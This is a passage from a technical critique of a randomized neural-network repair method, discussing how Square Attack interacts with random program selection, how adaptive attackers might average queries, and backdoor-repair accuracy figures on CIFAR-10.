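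Suppose an image has an average loss of 1.0 over the 30 programs but scores 1.3 on one draw. Square Attack keeps only changes that raise the loss, so any later change must score above 1.3. If a change raises the average to 1.1, most draws will still score below 1.3, and the attack will usually discard the improvement.

A tailored black-box attack would query each candidate several times and average the results, which takes more queries but no knowledge of the network. A white-box attacker could do better by averaging the gradient over all 30 programs, without sampling. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen report neither test. They defend the black-box setting as more realistic because customers of an online service see only its outputs, but those customers can also repeat queries. Until someone tests these attacks, the comparison with adversarial training holds only for Square Attack as Torchattacks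 runs it.

The programs do seem to repair something when the attack is fixed in advance. On a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, a single program raised accuracy on images with the trigger from 15.89 to 43.06 percent, compared with 19.66 percent for the better of two NNrepair versions. Choosing at random among 30 programs gave only 34.18 percent. The trigger is the same white square every time, so there is no adaptive attack for the randomness to disrupt.
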